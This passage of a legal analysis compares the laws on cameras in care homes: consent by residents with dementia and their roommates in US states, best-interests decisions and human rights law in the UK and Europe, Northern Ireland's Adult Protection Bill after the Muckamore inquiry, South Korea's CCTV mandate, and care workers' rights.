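In Illinois and Minnesota, a surrogate can sign the consent form only after someone has asked the resident whether she wants monitoring. The surrogate must tell her the type of device, the conditions she can place on its use, who may see the recordings and that she can refuse all recording. The form records the date, who was present and that she did not object. She objects if she declines "orally, visually, or through the use of auxiliary aids", so a shake of the head should count. She doesn't have to show that she understands what she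 is refusing.

Illinois requires an employee of the home to be present for this conversation. That makes it harder for a son to falsely claim that his mother agreed. But the home also learns about the camera before it is installed, and the witness may be a colleague of the aide the son suspects. Minnesota requires only a record of who was present, which fits with its rule that families can sometimes start recording without telling the home.

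As worded, the Illinois statute could let a plenary guardian install a camera over the resident's protests. The guardian has no duty to ask the resident, and the clause that makes a resident's objection decisive covers only the surrogates on the statute's list. Minnesota's list includes guardians, so an objection stops them too.

The statutes are less clear about what happens if she objects later. The woman described earlier, who turns away from the camera on her shelf, may have shown no reaction when her son asked her about it. In Minnesota a resident may withdraw consent at any time, and the home must make the original form available so that the withdrawal can be recorded. But a woman with advanced dementia will not ask for a form, so someone else has to notice that she is turning away, decide that it means no and act on it. Nobody is assigned that responsibility under the statute. Washington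 comes closer to assigning it, since nursing homes there must reconsider the monitoring with the resident at least every quarter.

### When there is a roommate

Shared rooms are common; in Florida, they hold 84% of licensed nursing-home beds, according to the Florida House of Representatives. All seven states that Levy and colleagues studied required a roommate's written consent to a camera, and so does Minnesota.

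If the roommate also lacks capacity, Illinois, Minnesota and Texas require the same procedure with her own clinician and surrogate. In Illinois and Minnesota her objection blocks the camera, though Illinois again makes an exception for plenary guardians. Texas leaves the decision to her surrogate. Washington's nursing-home rule has no separate procedure for such a roommate, but monitoring must stop immediately if she objects. Levy and colleagues point out that the two residents' families may be negotiating over a room where neither family lives.

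In Texas, a roommate can consent on condition that the camera points away from her or records no sound. How well this works depends on the room, since a camera that covers one bed may also record anyone who walks past it. Levy and colleagues criticise states for not specifying who must ensure that such conditions are met. The current Texas Administrative Code, however, makes the roommate or her surrogate responsible. If the roommate has dementia, the task falls to a relative, who may visit once a week.

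When a roommate refuses a camera, the home must try to accommodate the resident who wants it. A Minnesota home can offer to move that resident to another shared room. An Illinois home may offer to move either resident, so the roommate who refused could be the one asked to move. If no room is free, the home must check again every two weeks. A resident who takes a private room instead must pay for it, and Minnesota homes need not provide one to a resident who cannot afford it.

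In Minnesota, a resident with a camera must remove or disable it before a new roommate moves in, unless the new roommate or her surrogate has already agreed to it. If the resident doesn't, the home must take it down. In Texas, monitoring must stop until the new roommate consents.

### Conditions on when the camera records

Residents and surrogates can attach their own conditions. The standard forms in Illinois and Minnesota list options such as banning sound or live broadcasting and switching the camera off during medical examinations, dressing and bathing. They can also have the camera switched off during visits from a lawyer, a spiritual adviser or an intimate partner. Levy and colleagues class such pauses as situational constraints and fixed recording hours as temporal ones. They report that Utah required a roommate's written consent to state the hours she agreed to.

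These conditions protect the resident's dignity, but they can also keep the camera from recording mistreatment. Jean Peters and her sisters hid a camera on top of the refrigerator in the Minnesota assisted living apartment of their mother, Jackie Hourigan. According to KFF Health News, they saw and heard an aide loudly berate her and handle her roughly while helping her dress. They would have missed this if they had switched the camera off while she was dressing.

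Someone also has to carry out the conditions several times a day. Levy and colleagues doubt that overworked aides will manage it, and residents with dementia can't be expected to remind them. An aide who wants to hurt a resident has a further reason to switch the camera off before a bath and leave it off.

Washington has also limited which residents can have cameras. Levy and colleagues found that residents there had to identify a threat to their health, safety or property before monitoring could begin. The nursing-home rule, as certified in 2023, still contains that condition. The state dropped it for assisted living in 2020, as the Washington Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring equipment* shows, and for adult family homes in 2021. An assisted living facility and the resident must still agree how long any monitoring by the facility will last.

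### Signs, tampering and retaliation

Some statutes require signs or visible cameras so that people know they may be on camera. Every Minnesota home must post a sign at its visitor entrances, even if no resident has a device. Illinois requires signs at the entrances and on the door of each monitored room, and the camera must be conspicuous. Texas also requires a notice at the room. Levy and colleagues report that Texas cameras must be in plain view, but the current rule only allows a home to require this. A sign is usually the only notice care workers get, and the seven laws that Levy and colleagues studied gave them no say in the monitoring.

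The staff at Neilson Place would probably have broken Minnesota's current statute if it had been in force in 2017. It prohibits anyone from knowingly obstructing or tampering with a resident's camera without permission from the resident or her surrogate. The state can order the home to correct a violation and fine it up to $500 if it doesn't. In Illinois, tampering is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the person does it to conceal another felony, such as a serious assault.

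Minnesota homes may not turn away, remove or punish a resident for wanting or refusing a camera, and any contract term that limits these rights is void. Texas can fine a nursing home $500 each time it discharges or refuses to admit someone over a camera request. Illinois's nursing-home law makes intentional retaliation over a camera an offence, with a fine of up to $10,000, although Levy and colleagues leave Illinois off their list of states with rules against retaliation. *Public Act 103-1069* added a more general ban on retaliation against nursing-home residents in Illinois.

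It's hard to tell how much difference these rules make in practice. Several relatives told KFF Health News that administrators had said cameras weren't allowed but never raised the subject again, and the cameras stayed in place. A family that accepted what the administrator said would have removed its camera.

### Hidden cameras

A family that expects retaliation may not want to tell the home about a camera. Texas was the only one of the seven states in the 2019 comparison to permit covert monitoring, in which the camera is not in open view and the home does not know about it. A Texas home may not discharge a resident because of covert monitoring. But once the home discovers the camera, the family must meet all the ordinary requirements, including the roommate's consent, before recording can continue.

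The Texas Department of Human Services' *Information Regarding Authorized Electronic Monitoring*, a form for new residents to sign, warns that anyone who places a device may be liable for unlawfully violating another person's privacy. It also says that people who place a hidden camera, or go along with one, give up their own privacy rights in what it records. A roommate who did not know about the camera has not gone along with it, so she might still sue if she learned of it.

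Minnesota offers a narrower exception. A family may record for up to 14 days without telling the home if it reasonably fears retaliation, if the home has not answered a written complaint in time, or if the family has already reported its concerns to the police or the state's abuse reporting centre. The family must send the consent form to the state's Ombudsman for Long-Term Care. If it relies on fear of retaliation and the camera then shows suspected maltreatment, it must report the maltreatment promptly. The exception removes only the duty to notify the home, so the family must still ask the resident and get the roommate's consent.

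### Who may see the recordings

In Illinois, the home may not look at a resident's recordings without written consent from her or the person who consented for her. Minnesota applies this rule to everyone, not only the home. In both states, people may generally share footage only to address the health, safety or welfare of residents. In Minnesota, a grandson who posted a clip of his grandmother's confusion for entertainment could be liable.

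Those limits do much less to control what the surrogate watches. A daughter who consents for her mother can also authorise access to the recordings, and neither statute restricts her to watching the hours when she suspects abuse occurred.

In Texas, failure to report abuse is a crime. For the purpose of this duty, the law treats a person who monitors on a resident's behalf as having watched each recording within 14 days. A camera that runs all day produces 336 hours of recordings in that time. A relative with a job will not watch all of the footage, but the law still treats them as having seen any assault it contains.

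States differ on whether footage can be used in court. Texas and Illinois courts can admit it if it shows the date and time and has not been edited, and in Texas this includes covert recordings. When Levy and colleagues compared the laws, New Mexico barred footage from civil actions against a home that had not known about the camera. Some states also protect the home from privacy claims. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code, a resident or her surrogate who wants to use a camera openly in a nursing home must release the home from civil liability for privacy violations connected with the device. The Florida bill contained a similar release, but the state's health care regulator objected that it would breach Florida's bill of rights for assisted living residents.

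### One shared room in Minnesota and Texas

Suppose Ruth and Edna share a nursing-home room. Both have dementia, and neither can understand what a camera would involve. Ruth's daughter has seen bruises on her mother and wants to install a camera. When anyone shows Edna the camera, she shakes her head and pushes it away.

In Minnesota, the daughter first needs a finding from Ruth's medical professional and authority to act, for instance as her health care agent. She explains the camera to Ruth, who smiles and says nothing. Ruth has not objected, so the daughter can sign for her. Edna's son, who is her health care agent, has no objection to the camera, but he must still ask his mother. She shakes her head. He cannot override her, so the camera can't go up.

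The 14-day exception doesn't remove the need for Edna's consent, so the daughter's fear of retaliation makes no difference. The home can offer to move Ruth to another shared room, but the daughter would then need the new roommate's consent. The statute has no rule about repeated requests, so it is unclear whether Edna's son may ask her again next week, with a smaller camera or on a better day. One more conversation seems fair if a blinking light frightened her, but asking every day until she nods would make her right to object meaningless.

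In Texas, if a physician records that a resident lacks capacity, and the resident has no spouse and named nobody in a medical power of attorney, an adult child can request a camera with the agreement of their siblings. Nobody has to ask the resident. If a roommate also lacks capacity, the roommate's son, if he is next in line to decide for her, can consent on condition that the camera faces away from her bed and records no sound. The camera can then be installed even if the roommate shakes her head.

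If Edna's son refuses consent, Ruth's daughter can't monitor openly while Ruth and Edna share a room. She could still hide a camera. Levy and colleagues note that the Texas provisions on covert monitoring do not mention roommate consent. The daughter would risk a privacy claim on Edna's behalf, but the home could not discharge Ruth because of the camera.

If Ruth objected to a camera, the Minnesota statute would stop her daughter from installing one, even if a court had made the daughter Ruth's guardian. Texas has no equivalent rule. Ruth could ask for someone to cover the lens to protect her dignity, and the home would have to comply, but she would need to know that she could ask.

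If an aide is causing Ruth's bruises, Minnesota's rule leaves her without a camera because of a gesture Edna may not remember making. If the bruises come from a bed rail, the Texas rule allows Edna to be recorded against her will with no benefit. Minnesota's mistake is easier to correct, because the daughter can still report the bruises, ask for a medical examination or accept the move, whereas nobody can undo months of recording Edna.

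### Residents' interests and their families'

Levy and colleagues mainly criticize most of these laws for treating a surrogate's wishes as if they were the resident's own. A typical provision lets "a resident or her representative" consent, with no guidance on how the representative should decide. The newer Minnesota statute partly shares this weakness. It requires the surrogate to ask the resident, but if the resident does not object, it does not require the surrogate to follow the resident's known values or consider her best interests. The objection rule therefore does not protect a resident who guarded her privacy all her life but now says nothing.

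Levy and colleagues also warn that a relative could use embarrassing footage to intimidate or extort a resident. They cite research that adult children and spouses are the most common perpetrators of elder abuse. That research covers older people in general, most of whom live at home. It probably overstates the danger from relatives in a care home, where staff have far more contact with the resident. But a camera does let a controlling relative watch the resident between visits.

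Levy and colleagues single out Illinois and Washington as exceptions. Illinois has a procedure for asking the resident, and Washington requires a court order before a guardian or attorney can consent to sound recording. Minnesota followed the Illinois model a few months after their article appeared, so their criticism applies less to Minnesota's law than to the ones they studied.

Advocates for cameras reply that families are often a resident's only protection. Jean Peters's mother was often still in bed at mid-morning, in soaked clothes, and her weight fell to 94 pounds. When the family complained, administrators made excuses. The hidden camera confirmed the family's suspicions, and Peters, a retired nurse-practitioner, later helped found the group that lobbied for Minnesota's law. A law that distrusted families too much would leave residents like Peters's mother in the care of the people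 neglecting them.

This is a good reason to let families act quickly and without the home's permission, but a weaker reason to let them ignore a resident who refuses. Hourigan's daughters needed protection from eviction and a way to record before the home knew, and Minnesota now offers both while still requiring the family to ask the resident. The rule does harm when a frightened resident refuses a camera that would have exposed her abuser, but most families will never face that case.

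Levy and colleagues also point out that when protection depends on families, it reaches only residents whose relatives have the time, money and technical skill to run a camera. The advocates' reply cannot resolve this problem. To help with the cost, New Jersey and Wisconsin lend cameras to worried families, and Illinois law provides for up to $50,000 a year, if the legislature funds it, to buy cameras for residents on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A resident with dementia and no visitors would still have nobody to request a camera or watch the recordings.

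## Best-interests decisions and human rights law outside the United States

England and Wales have no statute on cameras in care homes, so they have no consent form like Minnesota's and no list of relatives entitled to sign one. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions that anyone makes for an adult who lacks capacity, including those about cameras. Unlike most American camera statutes, it sets a standard for these decisions, but it gives no veto to a resident who objects to a camera.

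### Assessing capacity under the 2005 Act

The Act presumes that an adult has capacity. Anyone who claims that she lacks it must show this on the balance of probabilities, after taking all practicable steps to help her decide, and may not infer incapacity merely because her choice seems unwise.

To make a decision, a resident must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice. She lacks capacity for that decision if she cannot do one of these because of an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the functioning of her mind or brain. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court told assessors to define the decision first, then ask whether the person can make it, and only then ask whether an impairment explains why she can't. An assessor who starts from a dementia diagnosis may fail to ask whether the resident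 can decide about the camera.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The mother would need to understand what the camera does and that, without it, nobody may find out where the bruises come from. She doesn't need to remember this later, provided she can remember it while she is deciding.

The Act doesn't require a doctor to assess capacity. The person proposing to act normally does so. For a provider's camera, that may be the home's manager, who would then be judging whether a resident has the capacity to refuse equipment the manager wants to use. Section 5 protects people from liability for acts connected with someone's care if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the person had capacity, and reasonably believed both that the person lacked it and that the act was in their best interests. A manager who had given identical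 answers on the assessment form for every resident on a corridor would struggle to show that they had met these conditions.

### Which relatives can decide

Being next of kin gives the son no power to decide. He has authority only if his mother gave him a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare while she still had capacity, or if the Court of Protection, which handles disputes under the Act, appointed him her deputy with suitable powers.

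An attorney or deputy with the right authority makes the decision, but must make it in the resident's best interests. They could also refuse to let the provider put a camera in the resident's bedroom. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 doesn't protect staff who go against a valid decision by an attorney or deputy, so a home that thought the decision was wrong would have to ask the court.

If he lacks that authority, the decision-maker must still consult him where practicable and appropriate. The decision-maker asks him what he thinks would be best for his mother and, more usefully, what he knows of her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. If his sister disagrees, the decision-maker listens to her too. Siblings in England don't vote on the decision, whereas in Illinois a brother can block a camera and in Texas a majority can approve one.

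Even someone with power of attorney for a resident may be unable to get a camera installed. In *N v ACCG* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the Court of Protection can choose only among the options available to the person. If a provider's contract bans family cameras, a finding that one would be in the resident's best interests doesn't create a right to install it. The family would need a separate argument, perhaps from contract or human rights law, whereas a family in Minnesota can rely on the state's statute.

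A resident without relatives has less protection. The Act requires an independent advocate for certain decisions, including serious medical treatment and some moves into a care home, when there is nobody suitable to consult. A decision to film her bedroom does not by itself trigger that requirement.

### The best-interests decision and less restrictive options

Section 4 of the Act requires the decision-maker to consider whether the resident may regain capacity, involve her as far as possible, and take account of her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything she wrote down while she had capacity. In *Aintree v James* (2013), a case about life-sustaining treatment, the Supreme Court added that decision-makers should try to put themselves in the patient's place. The son's decision therefore depends more on how his mother would see the matter than on his own peace of mind.

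Before acting, the decision-maker must also consider whether something less restrictive of the resident's rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively. They don't have to choose a less restrictive measure that won't work, but they do have to say what the camera is for.

If the purpose is to explain the bruises, a doctor could examine her and record their position and age, and the local authority could make safeguarding enquiries. If neither settled the matter, the home might have two aides wash her together, though that could stop the bruising without revealing its cause. A more direct way to find the cause would be to record only the morning wash for two weeks and have a nurse from outside the home review the footage if a new bruise appeared. Round-the-clock footage on the son's phone, with no end date, would be much harder to justify for the same purpose.

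Her habit of turning away from the camera counts at every stage, but it doesn't settle the matter as it would in Minnesota. This flexibility could protect a frightened resident whose abuser has taught her to refuse help. It also lets a determined decision-maker carefully record her objection and then override it. Her protection depends on the quality of the reasons and on somebody's willingness to challenge them, and she is unlikely to bring a court case herself.

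### When monitoring bears on deprivation of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty and requires a lawful procedure before the state confines anyone. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who cannot consent to her living arrangements is deprived of her liberty if she is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave. This applies even if she is content and treated kindly. Many residents of dementia units met this test even in homes without cameras.

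Monitoring can contribute to the supervision of a resident, although a camera doesn't itself stop anyone leaving. How staff use the information matters more than the device. A night aide who looks in twice on a woman behind an unlocked door may not be supervising her continuously. The case that she is under continuous supervision is stronger if a bed sensor summons the aide each time she gets up and the aide always leads her back. The same sensor might instead allow the home to remove her bed rails and let her walk about.

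A care home in England or Wales that deprives a resident of her liberty must seek authorisation from the local authority under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. At least two assessors examine her capacity, mental health and best interests, among other things. An authorisation lasts up to a year, and she gets a representative and the right to challenge it in court. The authorisation permits only the confinement, so any camera needs its own justification. But the assessors are among the few outsiders who might ask why a camera is there, and they can recommend conditions on the authorisation.

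Parliament legislated in 2019 to replace these safeguards with the Liberty Protection Safeguards. The government shelved the new scheme in 2023, then announced in October 2025 that it would consult on it again. That same month, the Supreme Court heard a reference from the Attorney General for Northern Ireland about whether a person who lacks capacity can validly consent to confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings. Under the 2014 approach, a resident kept behind a locked door gets an outside review even if she seems happy there. If her apparent happiness can count as consent, she may not get that review, and the home's own best-interests record may be the only check on how closely it monitors her.

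### What Articles 3 and 8 require

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and the home. A public authority may interfere with either only if the interference has a proper legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting health or preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. On the last point, British courts ask four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat* (2013):

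1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the effects on the people whose rights it limits?

A short recording meant to explain fresh bruises is easier to justify under the second question than a permanent camera meant to deter abuse, because there is little evidence that cameras deter it. A court wouldn't insist on a randomised trial, but weak evidence of benefit also makes the camera harder to justify under the fourth question, especially if it films someone undressing every day.

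Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions. In *Z v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that it also requires authorities to take reasonable steps to prevent ill-treatment they knew or ought to have known about, particularly when the victims are children or other vulnerable people. Unexplained bruises and a relative's complaint could trigger that duty. The duty doesn't require a camera, and an authority might meet it by suspending the aide and having a doctor examine the resident.

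Medical Independent, an Irish medical newspaper, quotes a report on England's care regulator by Professor Glynis Murphy, who later sat on the Muckamore inquiry panel: "The right not to be abused surely trumps the right to privacy." Murphy is right about the ranking, at least for abuse severe enough to fall under Article 3, since no public interest can justify it. But a camera will certainly intrude on privacy, usually with no certainty of preventing abuse. Murphy sets conditions that reflect this. Surveillance should be the least restrictive option and serve the service user's interests rather than the staff's, and covert surveillance is "likely to be very rarely justified".

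Article 8 can require states to protect a person's private life from other people. In *X and Y v Netherlands* (1985), a man sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in the privately run home where she lived. Dutch law required her to make the criminal complaint herself, which she was unable to do, and did not accept a complaint from her father in its place. The Strasbourg court found that the Netherlands had failed to protect her private life. Privacy law therefore doesn't always weigh against a camera, because abuse that goes unpunished for lack of a witness is also a serious invasion of a resident's private life.

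Under the Care Act 2014, a registered private care home must comply with the Convention when a public body arranges or pays for a resident's care. Residents who arrange and pay for their own care may have no direct human rights claim against the same home, though mental capacity and data protection laws still cover them.

### Northern Ireland's camera clauses

In June 2025 Mike Nesbitt, then Northern Ireland's health minister, introduced the *Adult Protection Bill* in the Northern Ireland Assembly to give adult safeguarding a statutory basis. Part 4 covers CCTV in nursing homes, residential care homes, day care settings and mental health units. Clause 44 would let the health department make regulations about installing and using CCTV to safeguard adults at risk, but Part 4 does not itself require or ban cameras.

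The regulations could prescribe assessments before installation, restrict filming in certain areas, and control who sees the images. They could also set out what happens when a resident refuses consent or lacks the capacity to give it. The clause does not specify this, so the department could give an objecting resident a veto, as Minnesota does, or have someone weigh her objection in a best-interests decision. The Assembly would have to approve the regulations. Breaking them could be an offence, with a maximum fine of £1,000 (level 3 on the standard scale).

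The clauses define a CCTV system as a closed-circuit television system plus anything associated with it that stores, processes or retrieves its images. Software that analyses video from the home's cameras would probably fall within this definition, but a microphone or radar sensor would not. A daughter's camera that streams to her phone over the internet is arguably not closed-circuit.

Clause 46 gives the care regulator, the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority (RQIA), power to enter homes, examine equipment and copy records. It may use those powers only to check compliance with the camera regulations. An inspector could use them to check that the lounge camera has the right sign beneath it, but would need some other power to look through the footage for signs of abuse.

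### The advice against a mandate

Some relatives of abused patients want cameras to be compulsory. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly health committee's *Report on the Adult Protection Bill* (March 2026), the department replied that it did not intend to require them. Its legal advice was that any mandate would be incompatible with Article 8 and therefore outside the Assembly's powers.

Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, a provision passed by the Northern Ireland Assembly is not law if it is incompatible with Convention rights, and courts can set it aside. An Act of the Westminster Parliament, however, stays in force even if a court declares it incompatible. A mandate is therefore legally riskier for the Assembly than for Westminster.

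Whether a mandate would breach Article 8 is more debatable. The likely objection is that a general duty would mean filming residents whom nobody has reason to think are at risk, without first looking for a less intrusive measure. This objection is strong against compulsory cameras in bedrooms but weaker for corridors and lounges, where residents expect other people to see them. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), a case about political advertising, the Strasbourg court accepted that legislatures may sometimes adopt general rules without assessing each case, if they have carefully examined the need for them. A mandate confined to shared areas, with exceptions and strict limits on viewing, might survive on that basis. The department has not consulted on CCTV, so it cannot yet rely on an examination of that kind.

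The committee agreed an amendment naming organisations that the department must consult before making regulations. It took no position on clauses 44 to 47 as a whole until the Muckamore inquiry had reported.

### What the Muckamore inquiry recommended

In 2017, CCTV revealed the scale of abuse at Muckamore Abbey, a hospital for people with learning disabilities. Most of the abused patients could not speak. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry published its report, with 106 recommendations, on 18 June 2026. In the *Chair's Address Introducing the Report* (2026), the inquiry's chair, Tom Kark, called CCTV "a difficult and contentious issue" and did not recommend making it mandatory. He said every facility should consider using it and consult families. He said facilities should also consider cameras in private areas, but use them only when that is in the service user's best interests, and that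 people outside the setting should oversee and analyse the footage.

It isn't clear what "every facility" covers. Savage's *Stormont health minister vows 'laser focus' after Muckamore abuse report* quotes a narrower recommendation, that hospital settings for people with learning disabilities consider cameras in public areas. A nursing home for people with dementia has different residents and more visitors, but the reasons for the recommendation also apply there fairly well. Staff at Muckamore often told families that patients had injured themselves or one another, and investigations stalled because there was no supporting evidence and the patient could not provide any.

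The call for outside oversight reflects what happened after managers learned of the footage. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry found that the health trust mismanaged the review of the recordings. The safeguarding officers who watched the footage had little support and no sensible procedures, and were reviled by many hospital staff. Their findings led to so many suspensions that the trust brought in agency workers, most of whom lacked training in learning disability. Patients remained at risk of poor care and even abuse. A home that installs cameras therefore needs a plan for replacing staff it may have to remove.

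The regulator, RQIA, did not make up for these failings. As Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises the report, RQIA carried out more than 100 inspections at Muckamore between 2009 and 2019. Inspectors acknowledged that their arrival changed how staff behaved. RQIA had statutory power to review the CCTV footage but never did, even after the trust and the police had watched it and raised serious concerns. Clause 46 would give a regulator new powers over cameras, but this doesn't ensure that the regulator will review the footage.

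### Where the Bill stands

Nesbitt had agreed to delay the Bill's Consideration Stage, at which the whole Assembly can debate amendments, until September 2026 so that members could take account of the inquiry. He resigned in August and Robbie Butler replaced him, according to the Meath Chronicle's *Robbie Butler named Stormont health minister* (2026). The inquiry gave the department six months, until mid-December, to say which recommendations it accepts.

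If the Bill passes, camera rules would take effect only after the department has consulted, drafted regulations and got them through the Assembly. The department expects the whole Bill to cost £120.8 million over ten years, and the finance department approved it on condition that the legislation would not start until it was funded. People who spoke to criminal justice inspectors feared that, without clear guidance and enough funding, the Bill would be implemented late and piecemeal, according to 4ni's *Call For Action On Adult Safeguarding Weaknesses* (2026).

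Northern Ireland's Mental Capacity Act 2016 is still only partly in force, and the committee noted that the powers to detain people had taken effect without the independent advocates meant to accompany them. To avoid a repeat, it agreed an amendment that would delay the Bill's new powers to visit, interview and examine adults at risk until advocates are available. The amendment covers clauses 5 to 8, so camera regulations could still take effect without an advocate for residents who turn away from the camera.

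### Ireland and Australia

Ireland has moved away from the best-interests standard. Under the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, anyone who intervenes for a person lacking capacity must give effect to that person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. A resident's turning away from a camera should therefore carry more weight in Ireland than in England, though it need not be decisive, because she may have said years earlier that she would want someone watching over her. Relatives in Ireland have no automatic authority to decide for her either, although a court can appoint one as her decision-making representative.

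Data protection law also applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a home to have a lawful basis for recording, to collect no more data than it needs and to tell people what it is doing. A relative's signature does not release the home from these duties. When England's care regulator was considering surveillance as an inspection tool, Medical Independent reported that its Irish counterpart had no plans to do the same.

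In Australia, whether a guardian can consent to monitoring depends on the state and on the wording of the guardian's appointment. Tribunals commonly appoint guardians for particular kinds of decision, such as health care or accommodation, so a daughter with authority over medical treatment may need to go back to the tribunal before she can consent to a camera. States also set different standards for these decisions. New South Wales requires guardians to give paramount consideration to the person's welfare and interests, while Victoria's 2019 Act requires them to follow the person's will and preferences unless overriding these is necessary to prevent serious harm. Conscientious guardians in the two states could therefore decide differently on the same facts. State surveillance laws may also restrict recording a private conversation, even if the guardian has consented.

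### What a mandate settles and what it overrides

Article 33-2 of South Korea's Long-Term Care Insurance Act requires operators to install and manage CCTV to prevent elder abuse and keep residents safe, a course that Northern Ireland's lawyers advised against. Homes must keep the recordings for at least 60 days. An operator need not install cameras if all the residents, or all their guardians, agree and the operator reports this to the local government. Recording in bedrooms, by contrast, requires unanimous consent.

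Unanimous consent is hard to get, so the default largely decides whether a room has cameras. If 30 residents use a lounge and each, in person or through a guardian, has an independent 95% chance of agreeing to a camera, all 30 would agree only about 21% of the time. For four residents sharing a bedroom, the figure is 81%. Requiring everyone's consent can work in a small room, but in a lounge it would nearly always let the most reluctant person decide. The Korean law makes cameras the default in lounges, so a single guardian who wants them can keep them on, while a single guardian who objects can keep them out of a shared bedroom.

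A mandate also avoids the confrontations between families and homes that American statutes try to manage. Families don't have to reveal their suspicions by asking for a camera, so the home has nobody to retaliate against. Residents with no visitors, who have no family to install a camera for them, get the same equipment as everyone else.

The drawback is that nobody asks whether the camera suits the particular resident. Edna, who shook her head and pushed the camera away in the shared-room example, could not stop one in a Korean lounge and could avoid it only by staying in her bedroom. An English decision-maker would at least have to consider her distress and look for another way to keep her safe. A camera could cause considerable distress to someone who believes that cameras watch her, as some people with dementia do even when there are none.

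A mandate limited to shared areas also leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether to record in private rooms. All eight serious reports in Care Protect's figures came from private rooms, and recording in Korean bedrooms still depends on consent, which guardians can give for residents who cannot. Compulsory installation does not ensure that anyone watches the footage. Guardians can ask to see it to check on a resident's safety, but a resident with no visitors has nobody to ask on their behalf.

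The Muckamore recommendation would place a duty on each home to consider cameras. If that duty applied to individual residents as well as buildings, someone would have to ask whether recording would help each resident, even if no relative raised the question, and weigh any objection the resident made. They could still decide against recording. Such a duty is much easier to reconcile with Article 8 than compulsory filming, although a home could satisfy it on paper by using one standard form for every bedroom.

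## What monitoring means for care workers and their legal rights

A camera that records a resident's morning wash also records the aide who washes her. The resident, her surrogate and her roommate may each have a say in whether the camera stays, but the aide usually has none, even though the recording could end her career.

### What American camera statutes give staff

American camera statutes generally give care workers no say in the monitoring and little notice beyond a sign. Minnesota's entrance sign says only that devices "may be present", so an aide can't tell from it which rooms have cameras. If she turns a camera to the wall to protect a resident's modesty, she may break the state's ban on tampering. Illinois recently gave residents of assisted living and shared housing the right to install cameras, according to Whig's *New Illinois law expands optional camera use in assisted living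 facilities* (2026), so more of its care workers will probably be recorded.

The Minnesota Statutes give staff one protection in disciplinary cases. An employer that proposes to discipline an aide over a recording from a resident's camera must give her access to it so that she can defend herself. She must keep the recording confidential and return any copy afterwards.

This right has several gaps. It covers only the footage that the employer relies on. An aide needs written consent from the resident or surrogate to see anything else, even if the surrogate is her accuser. The right applies only to devices that residents and families place in private rooms, so it doesn't help an aide filmed by the provider's own lounge camera. The statute also doesn't list this right among the provisions that the state health commissioner can enforce with correction orders and fines.

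Workers had little part in preparing the law. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Electronic Monitoring Workgroup Report* (2018) lists two associations of care providers, a family advocacy group and two state departments among the organisations that attended most of the workgroup's meetings, but no union. Staff discipline is not among the report's 16 topics. The group also left out bed sensors because they capture neither sound nor pictures. The camera statute therefore gives an aide no right to see a sensor log, even if her employer disciplines her because the log shows that she took nine minutes to reach a resident.

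Aides can also get into trouble over the conditions families place on camera use. LeadingAge Minnesota's *Electronic Monitoring FAQ* (2020), written for care providers, gave no definitive answer on how far a home must help with conditions such as switching the camera off at certain times. An aide may lawfully switch the camera off when the resident tells her to. But if the resident has dementia and a bruise appears while the camera is off, the aide may be unable to prove that anyone asked her to switch it off.

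### Sound, faces and bargaining

American workers have stronger protection against sound recording than against video. The federal Wiretap Act and Minnesota law generally allow someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees, while Washington, California and Florida generally require everyone's agreement. Levy and colleagues found that the camera laws of Illinois, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah also barred residents from using a device to intercept private communications without consent.

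In a one-party-consent state, a resident's consent may be enough to allow recording of an aide talking to her. It is less clear whether a surrogate can give that consent for her. Some American courts have let parents consent to recording for their young children, but a daughter's legal relationship to her mother is different. If two aides discuss their pay beside a sleeping resident, neither has consented to being recorded. A sign that mentions audio could still defeat their claim, because the law protects spoken words only where the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is recording.

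Workers' rights regarding video monitoring depend largely on the state. Connecticut requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, including by camera. Minnesota has no such general rule for private employers, though a 2026 state bill proposed to regulate electronic monitoring tools at work.

If software recognises which aide is at the bedside, biometric privacy law may apply. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and workers can sue over violations. But an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), a case about nurses who used their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Act's exclusion for health care treatment, payment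 and operations can cover workers' data. A nursing home could argue that the exclusion also covers face recognition used to protect residents. The Act may not cover software that detects falls without identifying anyone.

Unionized workers can have more say over monitoring. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer must bargain with the union before it installs hidden cameras at work. The union can't veto the cameras, but it can negotiate over where they point, who reviews the footage and when a recording can be used to start a disciplinary case. *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare won protections concerning AI. A nurse quoted in the article complained that hospitals required to announce new AI tools don't always do so. Most American care-home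 aides have no union, and an employer can't use a union agreement to remove a camera that a resident's family bought.

### Why European employers seldom rely on consent

Consent is one of the lawful bases for recording under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but people must give it freely. An aide whose manager hands her a consent form can hardly refuse without worrying about her job. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, therefore regards employees' consent as invalid in most cases. The Illinois release would not count as freely given consent, because an employer can demand it as a condition of the job.

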